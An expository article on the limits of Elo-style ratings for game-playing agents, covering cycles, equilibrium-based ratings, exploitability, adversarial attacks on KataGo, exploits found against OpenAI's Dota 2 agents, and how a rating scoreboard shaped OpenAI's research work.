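*Re-evaluating Evaluation* shows how to separate the part of the results that ratings explain from the part they cannot. The method starts with the log-odds of each pairing, where p_ij is the probability that agent i beats agent j:

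$$a_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

An even match has log-odds of 0, and a 90% win rate has log-odds of about 2.2. One unit is worth about 174 Elo points. Each agent's rating r_i is its average log-odds against all n agents in the pool, counting 0 for a game against itself. Whatever the ratings don't explain is the cyclic part, c_ij:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

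In the three-agent cycle, each agent's log-odds of 0, 2.2 and −2.2 average zero, so every rating is zero and the cyclic part accounts for all the log-odds. If the results fit the Elo formula exactly, the cyclic part is zero. A developer can check this by taking any three agents and adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The sum is zero if Elo fits, and 6.6 in the example.

Multidimensional Elo adds the cyclic part, or an approximation of it, to the prediction. In its simplest form, each agent has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y:

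$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

An agent's x and y can be treated as its coordinates on a plane. The extra term favours agent i if j lies anticlockwise from it around the centre, and changes sign if the two agents swap places. If three agents with equal ratings are at the corners of a triangle around the centre, each has an advantage over the next one anticlockwise. With the corners about 1.6 units from the centre, the formula reproduces all three 90% win rates.

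The same paper tests the method on seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and one rival Go program, Zen. Zen forms a cycle with two of the variants, one that uses a network that evaluates positions and another that uses a network that proposes moves.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-judging AlphaGo against move-suggesting AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
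| Move-suggesting AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against position-judging AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo predicts the right one in all three. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because multidimensional Elo used three numbers per program to describe only 28 pairings. The comparison still shows that the cycle was too large for ordinary ratings to describe.

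Multidimensional Elo improves predictions, but duplicate agents still affect the ratings because r is still an average over the pool. It also gives each agent a set of numbers but no overall ranking, as Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) note in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*.

### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* deals with copies by changing how much each opponent counts. In its method, two hypothetical managers each choose an agent to play for them, or a random mixture of agents, such as A half the time and C half the time. Each manager wants the highest average log-odds of winning. A Nash equilibrium is a mixture that no other mixture can beat on average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average log-odds against that mixture.

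In the three-agent cycle, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third, and all three score zero. Adding a copy of A splits A's third into two weights of one sixth. C's score is then 2.2 × (1/6 + 1/6) − 2.2 × 1/3, which is still zero. A hundred copies would split that third in the same way.

Nash averaging can also adjust for near-duplicate tests. When the paper used it to compare 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games, the human tied for first place. The paper concludes that programs had seemed better than humans partly because the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

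Nash averaging, however, would make a poor scoreboard for a training run. The best agents always score exactly zero against the equilibrium mixture, so a plot of the best agent's score over time would be flat. If each new version beats all the earlier ones, the newest gets all the weight, and the other versions' scores depend only on their results against it. Progress would then appear only as a fall in the scores of old versions, and an old version that no longer won any games against the newest would score minus infinity.

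Small changes in the results can also change the scores a lot. In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 beats agent 2 and agent 2 beats agent 3, both about 82% of the time, while agents 1 and 3 are almost even. If agent 1 wins 49.5% of its games against agent 3, all three agents tie at zero. If it wins 50.5%, it gets all the weight, and agent 2's score falls to about −1.5, a drop of roughly 260 Elo points. A few hundred games would not be enough to distinguish these two cases.

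The paper adds that the equilibrium can only account for the agents in the data, so the method works best with a diverse pool. The method also sets the weights itself, although the user may have good reasons to care about a particular opponent.

### Deviation ratings and language models

Duplicate questions are a practical problem in rating language models, because public leaderboards accept questions from anyone. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that people could raise a model's rating on Chatbot Arena by submitting many similar questions that it answers well. Even without manipulation, the ratings favour models that are good at the questions visitors happen to ask.

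Nash averaging works only for contests between two sides with opposed interests. Marris and colleagues extended its protection against copies to games with any number of players, including games where the players' interests partly coincide. They treat a leaderboard as a game with three players. Two players choose models that compete on a task, and the third chooses the task and is rewarded when that task clearly separates the models.

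The method finds a joint plan, which assigns a probability to every combination of two models and a task, such that no player can gain by ignoring the plan and always making the same choice. A model's deviation rating is the average gain from always choosing it instead of following the plan, which is zero or less. Many plans meet the no-gain condition, so the method picks one that makes the largest gain as low as possible. It fixes the ratings of the choices that set that limit, then repeats this for the rest. Adding a copy of a model repeats a condition that the plan already meets, so no rating changes.

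Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a test with 18 kinds of task. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, each with different strengths. Claude did well at writing code, for example, and Gemini at summarising. Elo gives a finer order than deviation ratings, but unlike theirs, its order depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains.

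Ties like these are common in ratings that use equilibria. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues argued in 2022 that agents in a cycle should have similar ratings, because none is better overall. They also found that some equilibrium ratings give no rating to an agent that another agent dominates. In a successful training run, every version except the latest could go unrated.

Another approach is to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes this method, and one application used 57 Atari games as the voters. Some voting rules ignore duplicates, but a vote records only the agents' order, so a narrow win counts as much as a huge one.

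Simple averages may be good enough for selecting agents in two-sided games. In a simulation by Marris and colleagues, eight random strategies competed, and each round replaced the lowest-rated quarter. Both simple averages and deviation ratings brought the group closer to equilibrium in a two-sided game with opposed interests, but only deviation ratings did so in a game where the players' interests partly coincided. Most self-play projects, including the one for Dota 2, train agents for games with two opposed sides.

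### Games with a clear order but no common scale

Ratings can mispredict results even in a game without cycles. Elo assumes that A's log-odds of beating C equal A's log-odds of beating B plus B's log-odds of beating C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) argues that many real games have a consistent order of strength but don't meet this stricter condition.

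If each of eleven versions of an agent beats every earlier version in exactly 60% of games, their order is clear, but their ratings can still overstate how often the last version beats the first. When a team tests each version only against the one before, the ten leads of 70 Elo points add up to a predicted win rate of 98% for the last version over the first, although the real rate is 60%. If all eleven versions play each other, the fitted gap shrinks to about 130 points, which predicts 68%. OpenAI Five's rating of 254 is mostly a sum of short steps like these, so it depends heavily on the assumption that log-odds add up. In a different game, the sum could understate the real gap.

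The failure can also put agents in the wrong order. In an example like those Bertrand and colleagues analyse, player 1 is the best because it beats both player 2 and player 3 in 55% of games. Player 2 beats player 3 in 95% of games, and this larger margin leads Elo to rate player 2 about 77 points above player 1. Those ratings imply that player 2 will win 61% of its games against player 1, but it actually wins 45%.

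Bertrand and colleagues propose a "disc rating", which in its ordinary form gives each player a strength u and a consistency v:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = v_i v_j\,(u_i - u_j)$$

A more consistent player beats weaker opponents more reliably and loses more reliably to stronger ones. Elo is the special case in which every player is equally consistent. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in a range of games and predicted them from the rest. On average, their method was more accurate than Elo and multidimensional Elo, with the largest gains in games known for cycles.

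They also fitted the model to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, they found a consistent order without cycles. The order was less clear in the strategy video game StarCraft II, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Both results describe experienced players, and cycles could be more common among beginners.

These corrections can also fail. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) constructed games without cycles in which the ranking part of multidimensional Elo, or of the disc model, gets the order wrong. They instead compress the win rates before fitting Elo, so that a 55% win rate and a 95% win rate count almost equally, and reverse the compression afterwards. With strong enough compression, this always recovers the order of a game without cycles. In the three-player example, it amounts to counting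 how many opponents each player beats, which puts player 1 first.

The remedy requires identifying the true favourite in every pairing, which can take many games. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even match takes about 10,000.

### How large cycles are in real games

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that cycles involve the most strategies at middling levels of skill. They picture a spinning top whose height stands for strength and whose width stands for the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. It is narrow at the upper end because few strategies are close to perfect, and at the lower end because losing to everyone is also hard. The middle is wide because it contains many styles of play, each good against some of the others.

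"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist in most complex games. The proof uses players who identify themselves through their opening moves, before either side has lost the chance to win. Each player then looks up the opponent in a prearranged table and plays to win or lose accordingly. Since the table can hold any pattern of results, it can include a cycle of any length up to the number of identities the players can signal. That number is 47 for tic-tac-toe and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for Go.

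Nobody would seriously play like this, so the proof does not show that cycles matter in practice. To test whether they do, Czarnecki and colleagues measured nine games, including Go, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II. For each game, they took a set of agents, found its equilibrium mixture, removed the agents in that mixture as the top layer, and repeated the process with the rest. In a perfectly ordered game without ties, each layer would contain one agent, so large layers are a sign of cycles. All nine games had the expected shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for Chinese chess.

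In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) objected that the agents in those nine games were all computer programs, often the same program with different amounts of search. They looked for cycles in human play instead, using databases of more than a billion online chess games. Cycles were most common at ratings between about 1,300 and 1,700, where most of the players fell, and became rarer above and below that range.

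This evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players into rating bands and treated each band as a single player, so the cycles they found are between bands, not individuals. Where two bands had no recorded games against each other, they filled in the result that Elo predicts, and Elo's predictions never contain cycles. Recorded games are probably scarcest at the extremes, so this step may have made the top and bottom look narrower than they are.

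Luck can also create cycles in the records when there are none in the players' abilities. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) found that 12.4% of the groups of three it examined in men's tennis formed a cycle, and 13.9% in women's. Suppose three players fit the Elo formula exactly, and the first has a 70% chance of beating the second, who has a 70% chance of beating the third. If each pair plays once, the results will form a cycle about 15% of the time. The tennis figures alone therefore don't show that any real cycles exist.

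Real cycles can arise when a rating combines different conditions. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three judges, and the same arithmetic applies to a game with three maps. On the first map, A beats B and C, and B beats C. On the second, the order from strongest to weakest is B, C, A, and on the third it is C, A, B. No single map has a cycle, but if the game picks a map at random, A beats B in two thirds of games, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds.

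Language models' relative strength varies a lot between games, and a combined rating could hide these differences. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from around the start of 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess and eighth at poker.

The poker results also show how one weak opponent can affect a ranking. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most chips, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Grok 4 was third in total winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, so more opponents like GPT-5 mini would probably have raised its average. First place was clearer because GPT-5.2 had a winning record against all nine opponents and so could not be part of a cycle.

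Cycles affect training as well as measurement. An agent that learns only to beat its latest version could go round a cycle indefinitely, winning each time without getting better overall. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, trained in a "league" that kept earlier agents as opponents. Bertrand and colleagues quote its developers as saying that self-play was "more forgetful" in this game and that playing all previous members of the league was meant to avoid cycles.

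Czarnecki and colleagues explain why a large group of opponents helps. In a simplified model, the game has layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If the group contains a whole layer, a new agent that beats all its members must come from a higher layer. With a smaller group, the new agent may only have found a style in the same layer that beats them all.

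If real games resemble this model, one number can order agents well when they are many layers apart, whatever their styles, so OpenAI Five's rise from random play to beating the world champions was real progress. It can also order agents well close to perfect play, where the layers are so small that few cycles remain. Bertrand and colleagues found a mostly consistent order even among the AlphaStar agents, which play a game known for cycles.

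The ranking is least reliable for agents of similar strength in the middle of the skill range, such as this week's version and last week's. An agent that beats the best humans can still be in the middle of that range. OpenAI Five had beaten them, but it lost heavily to Rerun, so it was still well short of the best possible play.

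## Weaknesses and skills that a high rating does not show

A rating can't show how an agent handles a strategy that no opponent in the pool uses. The Dota 2 team learned this in August 2017, when Pajkatt won a game against its agent by buying a magic wand early.

A magic wand gains a charge when an enemy uses an ability in its owner's sight, and the owner can spend the charges to regain health. Pajkatt bought a wand early, drew the agent into a fight, and then healed himself. The agent was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI had given its agents a few dozen item builds, or plans for what to buy, and this build wasn't among them. The ratings came from games between these agents, so no rated game could have exposed the weakness. The team added the build, and the agent learned to deal with it in further training.

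### What the public found

OpenAI also set up about 50 computers at The International and invited people to beat the agent by any means. These players played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

- Some players made the agent's creeps (small computer-controlled soldiers) chase them around the map. With dozens of creeps drawn away, the agent's tower eventually fell.
- Others bought two cheap items that made them faster than the agent at the start. This gave them an early kill, and they then needed only one more to win.
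- Several strong players killed the agent in the opening by landing three to five attacks in quick succession, which takes a lot of skill.

OpenAI's account does not give the number of games the players won, so we know that exploits existed but not how often they worked. OpenAI thought it could fix all three in the same way as the wand problem. It expected the five-player game to be harder because the agent would constantly meet unfamiliar situations.

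The OpenAI Five team randomly varied the heroes and their purchases during training. After the system beat OG, the world champions, the team tested it on the public again. Berner and colleagues explain that such a win shows great skill but doesn't prove that an agent can handle everything human players might try. From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five in an online event called Arena. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games.

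Many teams abandoned their games against OpenAI Five, some as soon as they saw which heroes each side had. OpenAI Five never abandons a game, so OpenAI counted all 3,140 abandoned games as wins, although a few teams probably left for technical or personal reasons. OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the 4,117 completed games, or 99.0%, so the counting rule made little difference to its win rate.

Arena is good evidence that ordinary players could not easily find an exploit, but weaker evidence that none existed, because the average team played only 2.3 games. The one-on-one agent faced more persistent opponents after The International. Brockman and Sidor told Y Combinator that one professional played it hundreds of times and ended up winning 20% to 30% of games. Sidor said this player had become about as good as the agent at its own style of play and had not found a trick.

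### The agent that looked broken

On 9 August 2017, three hours before Arteezy was due to play, the team tried its newest agent against its semi-professional tester. The agent took a lot of unnecessary damage at the start. The tester called it "completely broken" and ran in to show how easy it was to kill. Instead, he lost five games before he worked out how to punish the agent's opening.

The agent had learned to bait its opponents by letting itself look weak. When an opponent attacked, the agent turned round and won the fight. Brockman said this was a bad strategy against a very good player but must have been good against "the whole population of bots" the agent was playing. The trick would have raised the agent's rating in games between those bots.

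The tester's first judgement was no more reliable than such a rating. He saw correctly that the opening was a mistake, but wrongly concluded from it that the agent was easy to beat.

About three more hours of self-play solved the problem, because the agent learned to counter the bait and stopped using it. For Arteezy's first games, the team used an older version for the opening and then switched to the new one. Self-play could correct this weakness because both sides could discover the bait and how to counter it. It could not have corrected the wand problem, because no agent could buy the wand early until the team changed the list.

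### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating measures average strength, or how well an agent does against the opponents in its pool. Exploitability measures worst-case strength, or how much the agent loses to the opponent best suited to beating it. In a fair two-sided game, let u(a, b) be agent a's average result against b, with a win worth +1 and a loss −1. Against a pool of n opponents:

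$$\text{average}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(a,j), \qquad \text{exploitability}(a) = \max_{b}\, u(b,a)$$

The average covers only the agents in the pool, while the maximum covers every possible opponent, including ones nobody has built. The opponent that achieves the maximum is called the best response. For games with more players or unequal sides, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, then averages those gains.

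In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can have the highest rating in its pool and the worst possible exploitability. If all the other agents always play rock, an agent that always plays paper wins every game and gets the highest rating. Its exploitability is 1, the worst possible value, because an opponent that always plays scissors would beat it every time. An agent that chooses uniformly at random only breaks even with the pool on average, but its exploitability is 0.

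In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute the best response to an agent, but researchers can train an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent's success gives a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, because a better opponent might win by more.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns from self-play, and its strength depends on how many "visits" it makes, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, the version they attacked was already much stronger than the best humans.

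Wang and colleagues' attacking program, the adversary, started from a random network and learned by playing fixed copies of KataGo. It faced early, weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones when its win rate was high enough. They then gave KataGo more and more search. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and took 0.13% as much compute to train. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

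On a scoreboard, this repair would have looked like a step backwards. The repaired KataGo won only 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, which puts it about 30 Elo points lower.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

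| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

On the scale above, a 97.3% win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.95. More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

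The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. KataGo is far above human level and beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle. If the adversary played only KataGo, its Elo rating would be about 620 points higher than KataGo's.

Adding the adversary to a large pool would hardly change KataGo's rating. Suppose KataGo plays 100 opponents equally often and wins half its games against 99 of them, but 3% against the adversary. Its average win rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, which lowers its rating by about 3 Elo points.

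Matches against outside opponents did not expose the weakness either. KataGo had shown its strength against Leela Zero and ELF, but both programs turned out to have the same weakness. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF.

People can learn the attack too. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

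### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against networks that had learned this defence. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still using a form of the ring attack.

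Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later networks and tried two of their own. First, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. Second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

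| Program | Repair | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. The December 2023 network also had a different weakness. An adversary beat it in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit, though this attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

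The repairs made attacks harder. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack's 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. A completely new adversary beat the nine-round variant in 81% of games at 512 visits, but even after longer training against more search, it won only 4% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but the defence did not carry over to slightly different attacks. Humans barely notice the differences between these attacks and can easily learn to defend against all of them. Because a different type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may learn to judge whether stones are safe in a way that works in those games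 but fails for rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or using methods that keep a varied population of opponents.

The evidence from 2026 is less systematic. Ke Jie, a Chinese player who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream that people could now beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", with messy moves that slowly wear the program down. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him but mentions no test. The method he describes resembles the known attacks, so the weakness may well remain, but his remark doesn't show how often the method works on current networks.

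KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in every game, as 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. Most observers had expected him to lose, because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals with the same advantage. Yet the Go expert who used the ring attack had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won. The two results involve different versions and conditions, but they show how little we can infer about a program's worst case from its strength in normal games.

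### Measuring exploitability in poker

Poker researchers have measured worst-case strength for longer. They can compute a program's exploitability exactly in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. *DeepStack* (2017), which introduced a program for no-limit hold'em, notes that exploitability has no visible relationship to head-to-head results in the fixed-bet game. Two programs can tie even if one is far more exploitable than the other.

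No-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, is too large for an exact calculation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) introduced a shortcut called local best response. It needs access to the strategy of the program under test, and works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats all possible private cards the opponent could hold as equally likely.
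2. After each of the opponent's actions, it updates these probabilities, using how often the opponent's strategy would take that action with each hand.
3. For each of its own possible actions, it calculates how likely the opponent is to fold, and how much it would win on average if the opponent stayed in and nobody bet again.
4. It picks the action with the highest expected winnings.

Local best response beat strong programs heavily even though it looks only one action ahead, so a perfect opponent could win more. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that every program in one set of tests was more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Always folding loses half a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) in one position and a whole one in the other, an average of 0.75 per hand. The programs had computed their strategies for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes,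 and made mistakes when translating real bets into that game. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), local best response also beat a surprising number of winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

A Pokémon agent has a similar weakness. Both players choose their moves at the same time, so a predictable player is easy to punish. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports that one version of the agent was competitive against fixed opponents but did worse against a local best response in every mode of play. For the final agent, the researchers calculated how much a best response could gain within the part of the game that the agent had analysed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gain was 0.117 if the agent always played its most likely move, but only 0.0004 if it chose moves at random with the probabilities it had calculated.

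Self-play can also make an agent harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) saved an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, at several stages of self-play training and trained new opponents to beat each version. In a small three-player form of the game, these opponents won about one point per round against an early version and steadily less against later ones. *Reinforcement Learning* used the same test in two-player games on the highest-Elo agent from each of several self-play methods, and found almost all of them harder to exploit than an agent trained alone. An agent's exploitability can therefore fall as its rating rises, but a team has to measure both to know whether it does.

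### Which skills an agent has gained

A rating also does not show what an agent has learned. When Sumail played the Dota 2 agent in August 2017, its rating had just gone up after further training. He noticed that it had started using one of its attacks from places where he couldn't see it. This stopped his magic wand from gaining charges because of a game rule that OpenAI's team had not known about. The higher rating showed that the agent had improved, but the team needed an expert human to identify the skill.

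*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One team of agents hides and the other seeks in a space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders get a head start and can lock objects so that the seekers can't move them. The agents earn reward only for hiding or for finding the other team, never for using objects.

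Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents went through six stages. They began by running and chasing. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders responded by locking the ramps away at the edge of the play area. After about 380 million games, the seekers found a flaw in the simulation that let them climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders finally learned to lock all the boxes before building.

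Baker and colleagues point out that Elo and TrueSkill track improvement more reliably than reward does, but do not show whether agents have made a new adaptation or improved an old skill. A seeker's rating could rise because it had learned to use ramps or because it had learned to run faster. Baker and colleagues also recorded how far the agents moved boxes and how many they locked. These counts helped to mark the stages, but researchers have to decide in advance what to count, which is harder in more complex games.

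"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" introduces five tests of particular skills, using the same kinds of objects as its hide-and-seek game. It trains the hide-and-seek agents further on each test and compares them with two other groups. One group started with untrained networks, and the other had first learned by exploring alone, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
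|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remember how many boxes went left and right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the explorers |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both groups |
| Sequential lock | Work out the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both groups |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both groups |
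| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the untrained group, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is surprising, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the scene, but that their skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to separate from it. An agent may therefore score poorly on such a test because it can't transfer a skill it has. The differences between groups were also small, and most tests compared only three training runs per group.

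Baker and colleagues also tested agents saved at different stages of training. Memory, as measured by the navigation tests, improved over time. Skill at handling objects showed no relationship with progress in the game, and the ability to count hidden objects seemed to come and go. A single rising rating would not have shown these differences.

### The case for the rating

A defender of ratings can reply that no finite set of tests finds every weakness. If nobody used a particular exploit in Arena's 7,257 games, and those games were a random sample of public play, the exploit would probably turn up in fewer than one public game in 2,400. But a player who knew it could use it in every game. KataGo had been public for about three years, with many professionals among its users, before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack.

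Training an adversary against an agent can also fail to reveal its weaknesses. In the nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. But these adversaries had got stuck during training, and the final adversary beat all of those versions.

The highly rated agents also did what their developers wanted. The 2017 agent beat top professionals, even though the public soon found ways to exploit it, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions. In a short match, a professional has little time to search for a weakness, so average strength is a reasonable guide to who will win. It is a much poorer guide when opponents can practise against a fixed agent for months or share exploits.

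Using exploitability as a scoreboard would also take a lot of compute. OpenAI could rate a new version of OpenAI Five every two hours, but each estimate of exploitability requires training a new opponent. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

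## How a single scoreboard steers a research team

OpenAI's Dota 2 team tracked its progress with a TrueSkill rating on the wall, and the rating also influenced what people worked on. The fullest account is Brockman and Sidor's interview with Y Combinator, published in November 2017, three months after the match against Dendi.

The team first planned the project around milestones, such as beating a particular player by a particular day, with a new one every week or two. The team missed these milestones, and missing them gave it nothing to act on, because nobody knew in advance which idea would work. Brockman contrasted this with ordinary engineering, where a team can divide a system into components and measure progress by how many it has built.

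The team then replaced the milestones with lists of experiments to run by the following week, and used the rating to judge whether the experiments had worked. People who hadn't finished their list needed to do more, but those who had finished it had met their goal even if nothing had helped. Brockman counted this among the most important changes to the project, and he said much the same about having a scoreboard.

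These judgements come from the people who ran a successful project. No comparable team worked on Dota 2 without a scoreboard, so nobody can measure how much difference the scoreboard made. Computing power was also growing, and OpenAI listed larger scale among the reasons for the 2017 gains. The five-player system trained on 256 GPUs in June 2018, and at its peak it used up to 1,536 for updating the network alone. A team with six times the hardware would probably have improved its agents even without a scoreboard.

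### Comparing methods by training speed

For the five-player game, OpenAI also used the rating to compare training methods. Berner and colleagues define the "speedup" of an experiment by how soon it reaches a chosen rating, T:

$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the baseline needs to first reach } T}{\text{versions the experiment needs to first reach } T}$$

If the baseline first reaches a rating of 175 after 10,000 versions and the experiment reaches it after 4,000, the speedup is 2.5. The table shows the main results, all from small runs covering early training.

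| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Eight times as much data per step | About 2.5 times as fast to a rating of 175 |
| Learning from data about eight versions old | Much slower |
| Using each piece of data two or three times | About half as fast |
| Using each piece of data about six times | The agent seemed to get stuck below 75 |
| Training with 80 heroes instead of 17 | About 0.8 times as fast |

The finding about old data changed how OpenAI built the system. At first, the machines that played the training games sent in only complete games, so some of the data was hours old when the network learned from it. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and updates based on the old data were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data after about every 30 seconds of play. A delay of eight versions is only a few minutes in a project that lasted months, and its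 harm would probably have gone unnoticed without a sensitive measure of progress.

The formula counts versions, so it does not measure how long training takes. OpenAI compared its usual system, in which playing and learning went on at the same time, with one that learned only from fresh data. The two did about equally well when measured in versions, but the usual system reached a rating of 150 nearly three times as fast in real time.

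A method that does well early in training may do badly later. One setting, "team spirit", controlled how far each hero shared in its teammates' rewards, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). At ratings below 125, agents learned fastest with a team spirit of 0. By 150 and 175, the best value was 0.5. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best in the end, because it rewards what the researchers want, and OpenAI Five finished its training at that value. If they had chosen the setting by how quickly agents reached a rating of 100, they would have picked 0.

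All the speedup results have this problem to some degree. The highest TrueSkill threshold was 175, but OpenAI Five did most of its training above 200. Most of the experiments were also single runs.

The rating helped little with decisions that had to be made within days. OpenAI Five gained an average of 1.4 points a day, so a setting that made learning 20% faster would add about 0.3 points in a day, no more than the noise in a single reading. Just before The International in August 2018, the team thought its agent was probably weaker than the best humans and looked for risky changes that might produce a sudden improvement. It kept altering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the network. The agent lost both its games, and Berner and colleagues later concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings.

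### What the scoreboard favoured

Sidor said that almost all of the team's daily work in 2017 was engineering, with perhaps a few person-weeks of machine learning science. The quickest way to improve results was usually to scale up an algorithm the team already had, so a good engineer was worth much more to the project than someone who spent months on an exotic model.

A scoreboard that changes weekly suits engineering work. Experiments lasted up to two weeks, so a larger training run or a corrected input could change the rating in that time, but an idea that needed six months of development would not have changed it for six months. The interview doesn't say that anyone dropped such an idea for this reason, and Sidor's preference for engineering may have had nothing to do with the scoreboard.

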